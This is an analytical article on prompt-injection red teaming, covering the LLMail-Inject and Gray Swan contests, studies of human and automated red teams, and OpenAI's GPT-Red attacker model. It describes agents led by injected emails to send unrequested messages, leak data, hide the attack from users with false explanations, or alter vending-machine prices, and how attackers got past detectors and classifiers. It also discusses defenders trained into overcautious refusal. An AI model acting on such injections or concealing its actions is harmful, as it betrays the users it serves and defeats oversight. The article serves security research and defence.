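Microsoft ran the LLMail-Inject contest with two European research institutes from December 2024 to February 2025. Contestants attacked a simulated email assistant that could answer questions about a user's inbox and send emails. Under Microsoft's published rules, each attempt was a single email to the user, and it succeeded if the assistant then sent an email that the user had not requested.

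In two of the four scenarios, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails. In the third, the user asked about a topic and the assistant searched the inbox, so the attack could work only if the search returned the attacker's email. The fourth was similar, but the assistant also had to send out sensitive data. Microsoft combined each scenario with five defence set-ups and two language models to make 40 levels.

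| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text of incoming emails so that the model can tell it from instructions. It does not detect anything. |
| Prompt Shields | Microsoft's trained classifier, which reads the text |
| TaskTracker | A trained classifier that reads a language model's internal values for signs that an email has changed the model's task |
| Language model as judge | A general-purpose model that decides whether the email is an attack |
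| Combination | All four together |

Prompt Shields is a different product from PromptShield, the detector that Jacob and colleagues built. The two language models were Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to give a developer's instructions priority over other text.

Participants knew which defence they faced but could not read the assistant's answer. After each attempt they got a few yes-or-no signals, such as whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether the email had escaped detection, and whether the model had tried to use its email tool. A successful email had to get past the detector and still get the model to follow its instructions, whereas an ordinary recall test checks only whether the detector catches the email.

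The first team to solve a level started with 40,000 points, and later teams started with slightly less, down to a minimum of 30,000. Everyone's score for the level then fell by 15% for each team that solved it, including the first. If only one team solved a level, it got 34,000 points, but if ten teams did, the first got about 7,900. This scoring gave strong teams good reason to work on the hardest levels, but no reason to attack a level again after solving it.

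### What the teams broke

According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, 621 people in 224 teams made 370,724 attempts, an average of about 1,650 per team. The top two teams each solved 36 of the 40 levels, and the next two each solved 35.

Each defence set-up appeared in eight levels, so a team that failed only four levels must have beaten every set-up at least four times, including the full combination. The winner was one person competing alone, so getting past a detector did not take a large organisation, at least for these defences. The person in third place called the contest beginner-friendly and approached it like a puzzle.

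In March 2025, Microsoft opened a second phase with two of the old scenarios and stronger defences. The organisers updated Prompt Shields, TaskTracker and the judge's instructions, added a step that cleans incoming text, and changed the assistant's own prompt. They also added a blocklist designed to catch the successful emails from the first phase and paraphrases of them. Nobody beat all the defences together in this phase when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, according to *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the paper describing the contest's data.

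That is a much better result than in the first phase, but the organisers changed too many things at once to tell which of them mattered. Participants also made fewer attempts, about 91,000, which is a quarter as many as in the first phase, and the prizes had dropped from $10,000 to $6,000. The two phases together had 839 participants and 461,640 attempts.

The overall winner would have liked to read the assistant's replies, and pointed out that a real attacker could first test attacks on their own account. The organisers agreed that some real attackers could do this, but noted that participants had succeeded without seeing the replies. Keeping a system's replies secret is therefore weak protection. The second-place team, from the security company Trend Micro, said that its experience building injection detectors had given it a significant early advantage.

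Microsoft's later paper *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes separate measures to prevent attacks, detect them and limit the damage. Measures to limit the damage include asking the user for consent and blocking known ways of sending data out. This blocking is deterministic, meaning that a fixed rule always gives the same result, however persuasive the email is. Microsoft advises developers to design systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

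### 1.8 million attempts on 22 models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger contest, which the company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making 1.8 million attempts to break agents built on 22 models. The 44 scenarios gave each agent simulated tools and rules to follow. An attempt succeeded if the agent broke a rule, for example by showing a user someone else's medical records. AI judges gave quick verdicts, and human experts reviewed appeals.

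More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model failed in every scenario. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect attacks 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the harm most relevant to an email assistant, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones.

Zou and colleagues calculate these percentages by dividing successes by user sessions, not by the 1.8 million attempts. One session can probably include several attempts, which would explain why their overall rate is 12.7% instead of 3.4%. Many of the direct attacks were closer to jailbreaks than to prompt injection, since some scenarios asked participants to obtain forbidden content such as scams or malicious code.

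Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude models. More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but it was not proportionally more resistant to attacks. All these results are for models from early 2025 or earlier.

The researchers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most came close to 100% with ten. Because these attacks had already worked, the replay measures how well successful attacks carry over to other models and repeated tries, not how often new ones work.

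### Attacks that the user would not notice

An agent that has followed an injected instruction may mention it in its reply, which gives the user a chance to stop the damage. Gray Swan's next contest therefore also scored whether the agent hid the attack from the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The contest had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios, with agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker wins if the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary.

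A program first checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then read the agent's final turn and scored it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. Every scenario required that the reply not reveal the injection, and some also required a false explanation. An attack had to score above 7 on each criterion.

This is only a rough measure of what a person would notice. The researchers chose the threshold of 7 from experience with earlier contests and did not test it on this data. No human users took part. Seven scenarios used only the program, so attacks in those scenarios did not have to pass the concealment check. Many products also show a list of the agent's actions, though Dziemian and colleagues argue that these logs are too long for most people to check.

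The requirement greatly lowered the published attack success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 8.5%. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met the other criteria in 24% of cases. Its overall rate of 0.5% therefore implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times the published rate.

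### How the models differed

The next table shows the success rate in the contest and in a later replay of 2,679 successful attacks. Kimi K2 cannot read images, so the researchers replayed only 2,449 attacks on it.

| Model | Success per attempt in the contest | Success in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
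| Gemini 3 Pro | not included | 16% |

The two smaller Claude models came close to Opus, at 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. All of these models date from 2025 and have successors, so the rates are a poor guide to what the same companies offer now. A single new version can change the rate a lot, as happened with Gemini 3 Pro.

Across the 13 models, the link between capability and attack success rate was too weak to distinguish from chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same score on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro found that the most capable version of GPT-3 was the easiest to attack. Developers have since trained models to resist injections, and differences in resistance between companies' models now seem to depend more on that training than on general ability. *Insights into AI Agent Security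 from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the NIST centre that helped with the analysis, suggests that such comparisons can help users choose a model.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because most models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with it on. Anthropic, whose models did best, had also proposed the contest and advised on its design. However, participants could not see which model they were attacking, and most models faced a similar number of people.

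The replay also showed that attacks that beat strong models work on weaker ones far more often than the reverse. The 44 replayed attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Attacks sometimes failed even against the model they had beaten before, so chance affects any single result. OpenAI later reused the contest for GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models.

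This contest tested models without the detectors that many companies run in front of them. The organisers asked the companies to switch off any filters and classifiers that ran by default. The results therefore show how often a model follows an injection that a detector has missed.

### What a success rate counts

The March 2026 contest produced 8,648 successes from 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. Participants could read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634, of which 12.8% succeeded. The 3.2% rate counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure, including any that would have succeeded if submitted.

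Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These counts exclude four scenarios from a pilot round. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, or 324 per scenario on average. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants should have broken about 80% of the scenarios (1 − 0.995^324), or about 30. They broke 13, so the successes must have been concentrated in a few scenarios that were easier or drew more attention. An operator whose product resembles one of those scenarios would face a much higher risk than 0.5%.

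The number of scenarios broken also depends on effort. Zou and colleagues' contest had roughly 1,900 attempts per model and scenario pair, against about 600 in the later one, so part of the difference between "every model in every scenario" and 35% may come from the size of the contest. The fall from 27.1% for indirect attacks in 2025 to 3.2% in 2026 is also a poor measure of progress, because the scenarios and denominators differ and the later contest usually required concealment.

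Prizes and feedback shape the results too.

| | LLMail-Inject, both phases | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 839 | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 461,640 | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Prizes | $16,000 | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| What participants learned from an attempt | yes-or-no signals | the agent's reply and a quick verdict | the agent's reply, and a verdict on request |

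Failure had little consequence in any of the contests, although LLMail-Inject limited each team to one attempt per minute. A real attacker who fails might lose an account or alert the victim. In the March 2026 contest, participants could also see the conversation before the injection and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The bound holds for attackers who know less than the participants did, but a more skilled attacker with the same information could do better.

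The 50 most active people, about a tenth of the participants, accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, stresses that successes kept coming at a roughly constant rate. This doesn't necessarily mean that people kept finding new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could score again with a slightly altered copy of a working attack. One person submitted a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

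None of these success rates includes harmless traffic. An agent that refused every request would have had a perfect record in all three contests, and so would a detector that blocked every email. *LLMail-Inject* is unusual in also reporting how the defences handled 1,000 ordinary emails from Enron. Individual defences flagged between 0 and 5.7% of these emails, and the full combination flagged 10%. The combined rate is higher because one detector is enough to flag an email, and the detectors did not all flag the same ones.

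Enron's emails may not be typical either. Fomin's detector flagged far fewer of them once its training data included other Enron emails, so the result for a company's own mail could be quite different. If the combination flagged 10% of harmless messages, the email assistant with 900 harmless messages and 100 injections would lose 90 of the harmless ones. Even if the combination caught every injection, almost half of its alarms would be false.

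## Human, automated and mixed red teams

Contest totals combine attacks that participants typed by hand with attacks they ran by script. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. They found that people who automated at least some of their attempts solved more challenges than people who worked only by hand. The challenges ran on Crucible, a free practice site owned by Dreadnode. All the authors worked for Dreadnode, which sells red-teaming tools and so benefits if automation looks effective.

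### The challenges and the players

In many Crucible challenges, the player has to extract a secret string that a language model has been given in its instructions and told not to reveal. In others, the player has to make the model produce a particular phrase, or reach hidden data through a model connected to a database or a command line. Players type to the model themselves, so these are all direct attacks, and some are closer to jailbreaks than to prompt injection. Most of the challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, which were already dated when the study ended.

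A few people and challenges account for much of the data. The median player made 18 attempts, while the most active made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total. One challenge drew a quarter of all attempts, and only 14 of the 311 people who tried it succeeded. Overall, 2% of attempts worked, but with repeated attempts people solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried.

### Telling scripts from people

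Players could use a chat window or send attempts from a program. Mulla and colleagues did not ask them which they had done but inferred it from the logs. They split each person's attempts on a challenge into sessions, starting a new session after any gap of more than five minutes, and classified the sessions in three steps:

- Simple rules settled the clear cases. A session with more than 1,000 attempts, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated. A session with 10 or fewer counted as manual.
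- A classifier trained on those cases scored the rest, mostly by the number of attempts, the variety of internet addresses and the regularity of the timing.
- Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o then read the sessions that the classifier considered likely to be automated, including the text of the attempts.

This process labelled 868 of 19,823 sessions as automated. The two language models often disagreed, with Claude flagging 580 sessions and GPT-4o 881. Mulla and colleagues counted a session as automated if either model flagged it, so the published total is at least 13 too low. They also think they mistook some people who typed at a regular pace for scripts.

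The researchers then looked at each person's sessions on each challenge, and called the approach hybrid, or mixed, if some sessions were manual and others automated.

| Method | Person-challenge pairs | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | about 6,280 | about 2,990 | 47.6% |
| Automated only | 160 | 123 | 76.9% |
| Mixed | 187 | 118 | 63.1% |

The study's headline figure for automation, 69.5%, combines the last two rows. Automation was involved in 5.2% of pairs (347 of about 6,630), but the abstract mislabels this as the share of users who automated.

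### Why the automated group did better

The players chose their own methods, so the gap between the groups may partly reflect who chose to automate and on which challenges. The published results for each challenge show that the automated group did not do better by picking easier ones. If the automated group had solved each challenge at the manual players' rate for that challenge, it would have solved about 48% of its challenges, which is almost exactly the manual group's overall rate.

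Skill and effort are harder to rule out. Someone who writes a script to attack a chatbot probably knows more about language models than the average visitor, and has decided to spend time on the problem. The manual group includes everyone who made a few attempts and left. The classification rules reinforce this difference because they count every session of 10 or fewer attempts as manual.

Mulla and colleagues report an average of 8 attempts per manual session and 472.5 per automated session. The second figure can't be an average over all 868 automated sessions, since they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the data. If the manual average is right, the automated sessions averaged about 72 attempts, which still gave them nine times as many chances to succeed. Automation has the advantage of making it easy to repeat attempts, but these figures don't show whether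 a script is better than a person who makes the same number of attempts.

Automation had the higher solve rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. But fewer than ten people used automation on more than half of the 30, so the results for individual challenges are unreliable.

### Where people were faster

When people succeeded by hand, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes when they automated. Mulla and colleagues describe manual work as 5.2 times faster, though the ratio of these medians is 7.7. The times are measured from a person's first attempt to the successful one, including any breaks.

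People were faster by a median of 13 minutes on challenges that call for a systematic search, and automation was faster by 12 minutes on challenges that connect the model to other software. The first result is surprising because Mulla and colleagues describe systematic search as a strength of automation. In one systematic-search challenge, successful manual players took a median of 3.9 minutes and successful automated ones 25.8, but 71% of those who automated solved it, against 47% of those who didn't. The comparison for a database challenge is unreliable because the study gives a median manual time of 167 minutes, although its own results table shows that nobody solved the challenge by hand.

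The researchers warn that these times are biased. Someone who finds the answer in 90 seconds has no reason to write a script, so nearly all the fastest successes count as manual. The times also exclude everyone who failed.

### Whether mixed work is best

Mulla and colleagues conclude that it may be best for people to find promising ideas and for programs to test many variations of them. This is plausible, but their mixed group solved a smaller share of its challenges (63.1%) than the purely automated group did (76.9%).

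That result doesn't refute the idea either. People who start by hand and succeed usually stop and count as manual, so the mixed group contains many people whose first method had already failed.

Comparing solve rates by the method people ended up using can be misleading. Suppose 100 people plan to work by hand first and write a script only if that fails. Fifty succeed by hand and are recorded as manual. The other 50 write scripts and are recorded as mixed, and 30 of them succeed. Another 100 people use scripts from the start, and 75 succeed. The data would show a solve rate of 60% for mixed work and 75% for automation, even though the plan to combine the two methods worked for 80 of the 100 people who followed it.

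The mixed group's lead over the manual group is no more conclusive, because anyone who tried a second method had by definition kept going after the first. The "mixed" label also covers very different ways of working, from typing one message and coming back later with a script to spending days refining a script by hand. A fair test would randomly assign people to the three methods and give them all the same challenges and amount of time.

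### People write the personas, a model writes the attacks

Crucible's players combined methods however they liked. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple instead designed a way for people and a model to work together. They wanted to find requests that lead a model to produce harmful output, such as discriminatory arguments or dangerous instructions, so their results concern jailbreaks more than prompt injection.

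A persona here is a short description of an imaginary person, including details such as a job, a background and sometimes a motive. A language model takes a harmful test request and rewrites it from that person's point of view. The researchers built two versions of the system. One runs automatically and can write its own personas, and the other, called the Playground, divides the work between a person and a model:

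1. The person describes a persona in their own words, chooses the test requests and can say which traits to emphasise.
2. The model writes the new versions of the requests.
3. The person edits them and tries them on the target, and can ask the model for further ideas.
4. The person can then change the persona and start again.

The technical test used only the automatic version. Deng and colleagues added personas to RainbowPlus, an existing program that varies requests by type of harm and style of attack. They ran each combination against six models, starting from up to 150 requests in a public collection.

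| Method | Average attack success | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| With the best single expert persona | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| With generated expert personas | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| With generated personas of ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Values in the last column are higher when the requests share fewer words. A single expert persona gave the highest success rate but slightly less variety than RainbowPlus alone, because all the requests came from the same persona. Generated expert personas improved both measures. Personas of ordinary users mainly added variety, and two that the researchers wrote had lower success rates than RainbowPlus alone.

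GPT-4o wrote the attacks, judged whether they had worked, and was one of the six targets. An independent judge would have made the result more convincing.

### What eleven practitioners did with it

Deng and colleagues then asked 11 people who evaluate AI systems for a living to try the Playground. Each spent about 10 minutes rewriting requests by hand, then 10 minutes with a tool that offers fixed categories of harm and attack, and then about 30 minutes with the Playground.

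The number of successful attacks rose with the number of edits participants made to the model's requests (correlation 0.79) and fell with the number of personas they wrote (−0.68). One participant made nine edits and had four successes, while the one who wrote the most personas made three edits and had no successes. Deng and colleagues suggest that refining a request is more productive than starting again with a new persona.

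Both correlations have simpler explanations. Each edit gives a participant another chance to succeed, so more edits would bring more successes even if editing required no skill. Time spent writing personas also left less of the 30 minutes for attempts. With only 11 participants, both correlations are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the first runs from 0.35 to 0.94.

The interviews may be more informative than the correlations. All the participants said the model produced requests they wouldn't have thought of, even though they had written the personas. Several used its suggestions to get unstuck, without following them closely. Ten of the 11 wrote at least one persona about themselves, and participants tended to hold back from harmful content when writing in the first person. One said an invented character made the work feel more like an experiment.

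The study doesn't show that a person and a model together beat either alone. The technical test involved no people, and the user study had no fully automated comparison. Participants also used the three methods in the same order, so they had practised before they reached the Playground. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for a larger controlled experiment.

### Which tasks to leave to people

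In the Playground, the model helps only to invent attacks. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole process, from choosing what to test to deciding which findings matter. It assigns each task to a person, a model or both, based on earlier research and 15 consultations with three industry practitioners.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choose what to test | A model proposes attacks, and the person uses, edits or ignores them |
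| Read the replies and decide what to do next | The person alone |
| Identify failures | A model flags possible failures, and the person confirms or rejects them |
| Write the report | A model writes a draft, and the person edits and submits it |
| Combine many reports | A model alone |
| Decide which findings matter | The person alone |

Park and colleagues tested the first four tasks on a simulated shopping assistant with 71 students, most of whom had never done red teaming. Each student had 12 minutes with the models' help and 12 without. About half started with help and half without, which avoids the ordering problem in the persona study. The failures they looked for included unsafe recommendations, invented product details and leaks of personal data, so this test also covers much more than injection.

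The average success rate rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 had no successes either way. With help, students tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5, though as a group they had covered every kind without it.

The students judged their own success, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement is real. With help, they made that judgment after seeing a model's assessment of what had gone wrong. Even the attacks they wrote themselves had a success rate of 12.9% with help available, compared with 4.4% without. The students may have learned from the suggested attacks, or the model's assessments may have made them more likely to call a reply a failure. Independent experts could separate the two explanations by judging the conversations without knowing which ones had involved help.

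Several results suggest that the students relied heavily on the models. They submitted 150 of 160 draft reports without changing a word. The model flagged a possible failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 96% of those. But they counted only 51 attacks as successful, so they must sometimes have recorded the same type without agreeing that the attack had worked. They rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical severity with the models' help and 14% without it.

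The students were more independent when choosing attacks. Twenty-one of the 71 ignored the suggestions, and 17 mixed them with attacks of their own. Some said the suggestions helped when they had no ideas but narrowed their thinking when they did. A finished verdict or report is easier to accept unchanged than a suggested attack, which still leaves the person something to decide.

A program can sometimes detect whether a prompt injection has succeeded, for example by checking whether an email assistant has sent a message the user did not request. People are then more useful for choosing realistic scenarios and deciding which actions would do the most damage.

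### Automated red teams still follow human instructions

A fully automated red team starts from instructions that somebody wrote. In November 2026, Feffer, Qian and colleagues measured how much those instructions matter in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words.

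They then took instructions from five real exercises and made 45 versions, each naming one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail. One attack model followed each version, producing 22,500 attacks on five target models. These attacks were also attempts to elicit harmful output, not prompt injections.

Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model. Someone looking only at success rates could therefore easily mistake a difference in instructions for a difference between models. Success also varied with the length of the instructions, from 14.9% for medium ones to 19.2% for long ones, though the researchers did not vary length separately from other features of the text.

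Feffer and colleagues argue that any published success rate should come with the instructions given to the red team, or at least a description of them. They also point out that an exercise can't rule out harms the red team wasn't told to look for. For example, an automated red team told to make an email assistant send unwanted messages might never test whether an injection can make the assistant hide a message from its user.

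### Why practitioners hold back

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, using the first two interviews to refine their questions. Of the other 15, 11 had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the existing tools, which they said were inaccurate, performed poorly or didn't fit their needs. One said that recognising harmful content often takes human thought.

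Most of these practitioners were looking for harmful output, and judging it depends heavily on context, so their complaint about judgment applies less to injections whose outcome a program can check. Their complaints about accuracy may also be partly out of date, since the tools have had time to improve since the study appeared in November 2025.

A few practitioners did use AI for particular tasks. One small team was short of test material, so it used ChatGPT to turn each example into several. Another practitioner wanted tools that adapt to different fields, and thought that experts in each field would have to supply the first examples and principles. This resembles the Playground, where a person provides the starting point and a model generates more material from it.

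The four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to know whether a tool's attacks were up to date, why it had suggested them, and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix. One worried that generated attacks would all become alike. Another said the job was turning from red teaming into managing red-teaming agents, which means somebody has to evaluate the agents too.

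Ren and colleagues describe some obstacles that better tools would not remove. Red teaming often began only after the product was finished, when serious findings were expensive to fix. In one project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and their manager hinted that they should let the defenders win. Automation could help such a team find more weaknesses, but the company would still have to be willing to fix them.

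Automation could spare people some unpleasant work. Several interviewees found it distressing to look at harmful text and images all day, and most of their employers offered no formal psychological support.

### What expert red teaming costs

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) give a rare figure for the cost of human red teaming. They paid seven experts about $20,000 for 144 hours of work, or roughly $139 an hour. Unlike most of the work above, their study tested indirect prompt injection. The experts attacked four models acting as agents in simulated banking tasks, and could see each model's replies and tool calls.

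The total is about $5,000 per model for one type of task. A company that repeated the whole exercise for four releases a year would pay about $80,000, not counting staff time. The prizes in Gray Swan's 2026 contest cost twice as much as the seven experts did, and its organisers also had to build the scenarios and judge the attempts.

The $20,000 doesn't give a price per successful attack, because in their main results Zhang and colleagues combine the experts' attacks with those from two automated methods and count a scenario as broken if any of them worked.

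## GPT-Red: a model trained to attack other models

According to OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), a human red team can test a model but can't write enough different attacks to train one. This is one reason OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models. GPT-Red searches for prompt injections that work on OpenAI's models, and the company uses them to train its next models to resist such attacks.

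This hardens the main model rather than producing a separate detector, so there is no threshold to set and no alarm for a person to review. The injected text still reaches the model, which has learned not to follow it. The equivalent of a false positive is the model refusing a harmless request or abandoning a task it should have finished. A company can still run a detector in front of a hardened model.

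### Red teaming the Atlas browser

OpenAI had tried a similar idea on ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, whose agent can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, a method that reinforces whichever of a model's attempts earn a reward. The attacker could test draft attacks in a simulator that returned the agent's actions and step-by-step reasoning. This gave it an advantage over outside attackers, because OpenAI does not show them that reasoning.

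In one demonstration, a user asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox causes it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Other attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. By December 2025, OpenAI had trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users, but the company still thought prompt injection would probably never be fully solved.

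### How the attacker and defenders train together

For Atlas, OpenAI describes finding attacks first and retraining the agent afterwards. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, the technical paper on the newer system, describe self-play, in which the attacker and several defending models learn during the same training run. Each round has five steps:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a place for the attack, such as the body of one email. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the agent to send out private data.
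2. The attacker writes a draft, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises.
3. The attacker submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules, and a rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The defender meets the final version partway through its task and carries on from there.
5. The program rewards each side according to the outcome, and training adjusts both.

The rules are meant to keep the attacks realistic. GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few ordinary files, but not the files that hold a user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will alter. It has no access to the defender's weights and can query it only a limited number of times. But it sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, often with the probability of each token, which is more than most real attackers would get.

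OpenAI made most of the scenarios by taking tasks it already used to train its models, such as browsing, handling email and writing code, and adding a place where an attacker could insert something. This makes the setting of the attacks realistic and lets OpenAI add scenarios as its models take on new kinds of work.

### Why finishing the task matters

An email assistant that never opened an email would resist every indirect injection. If training rewarded only resistance, a defender could learn to behave like that. OpenAI therefore also rewards defenders for completing the user's task. It has not published the exact formula, but a simple version might look like this:

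| What happens | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows a valid attack | 1 | 0 |
| The agent ignores the attack and finishes the task | 0 | 1 |
| The agent ignores the attack but abandons the task | 0 | 0 |

An agent that attempts every task, falls for 10% of attacks and finishes the task the rest of the time would get an average reward of 0.9, while an agent that always refuses would get 0. If the last row gave the defender a reward of 1, the agent that always refuses would get a higher reward than the useful one.

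Training against injections can make a model overcautious, as it did with the SecAlign models. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6 for unnecessary refusals and found its normal abilities unaffected. The announcement gives no refusal rate to compare with a detector's false positive rate.

### What self-play adds

Wallace and colleagues tested self-play in smaller experiments on direct injections. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and a model that learned through self-play. Defenders that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant.

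When OpenAI trained the attacker but not the defender, the attacker became good at beating that defender but was worse against others, and it was more likely to keep repeating one kind of attack. Early runs of self-play with a single defender often had the same problem, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that beat one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

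In another experiment, an attacker that revised its draft after each result succeeded more often than one that used the same number of queries on separate attempts, especially when that number was large.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, with about as much computing power as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent main models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest published training run devoted to safety. They did not repeat the comparison between kinds of attacker at that scale.

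### The comparison with people

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the indirect injection contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red had not been trained on any of the scenarios.

OpenAI does not say whether it matched the time or the number of attempts, and some of the other conditions clearly differed.

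| | People in the contest | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Time | two weeks for most scenarios | not stated |
| Attempts | could try repeatedly before submitting | could query the target repeatedly, number not stated |
| Feedback | the agent's reply, and a verdict on request | results from the target, exact contents not stated |
| Target | free choice among 13 models with hidden names | GPT-5.1 |
| Had to hide the attack from the user | in most scenarios | not stated |

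It is also unclear what the 13% measures. The announcement describes it as a share of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues call it an average attack success rate. In the contest, people broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios, even though attacks on Opus succeeded less often per attempt than attacks on any of the other 12 models, so it would be surprising if people had broken GPT-5.1 in only 13% of scenarios. The figure is more likely the average success rate of individual human attacks.

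In that case, OpenAI compared a typical human attack with the version GPT-Red chose after testing its drafts. If each human attack had an independent 13% chance of success, 13 attacks would be enough for an 84% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.87^13). People would probably need more because some scenarios are much harder than others, but the gap between the human and GPT-Red success rates depends on how many attempts each side gets.

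OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 also suggest that access to the target matters. Without it, GPT-5.5 did about as well as people. It did much better when it could test its draft attacks on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, so its training must account for part of its lead.

The benefit of training was clearest on difficult tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same tools and had them attack a version of Codex, its coding agent, in ten scenarios that involved stealing data. Over three runs each, the two made similar progress on the easy scenarios. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red continued to succeed in harder ones.

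Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it does not consider. In the contest test, OpenAI supplied the scenario, the harmful goal and the place for the attack. A human red team usually has to choose these itself, and its choices determine which weaknesses it can find.

### The vending machine

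OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and in July new safeguards were being tested.

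The test covered only one machine, so it can't establish a success rate, but it shows that attacks developed on a close copy can work on the real system. Outside attackers may be able to practise similarly on their own accounts, as the winner of Microsoft's email contest pointed out.

### What happened to the defended models

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One version, Sol, had one-sixth as many failures on OpenAI's hardest direct injection test as the company's best production model from four months earlier. The announcement does not give the two failure rates, so the drop could be from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%.

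Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Indirect injections worked more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates from OpenAI's August update of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna is smaller than Sol but had a lower rate, so greater capability again did not bring greater resistance.

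The improvement was largest for a class of direct attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered and that Ye and colleagues found independently at about the same time. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

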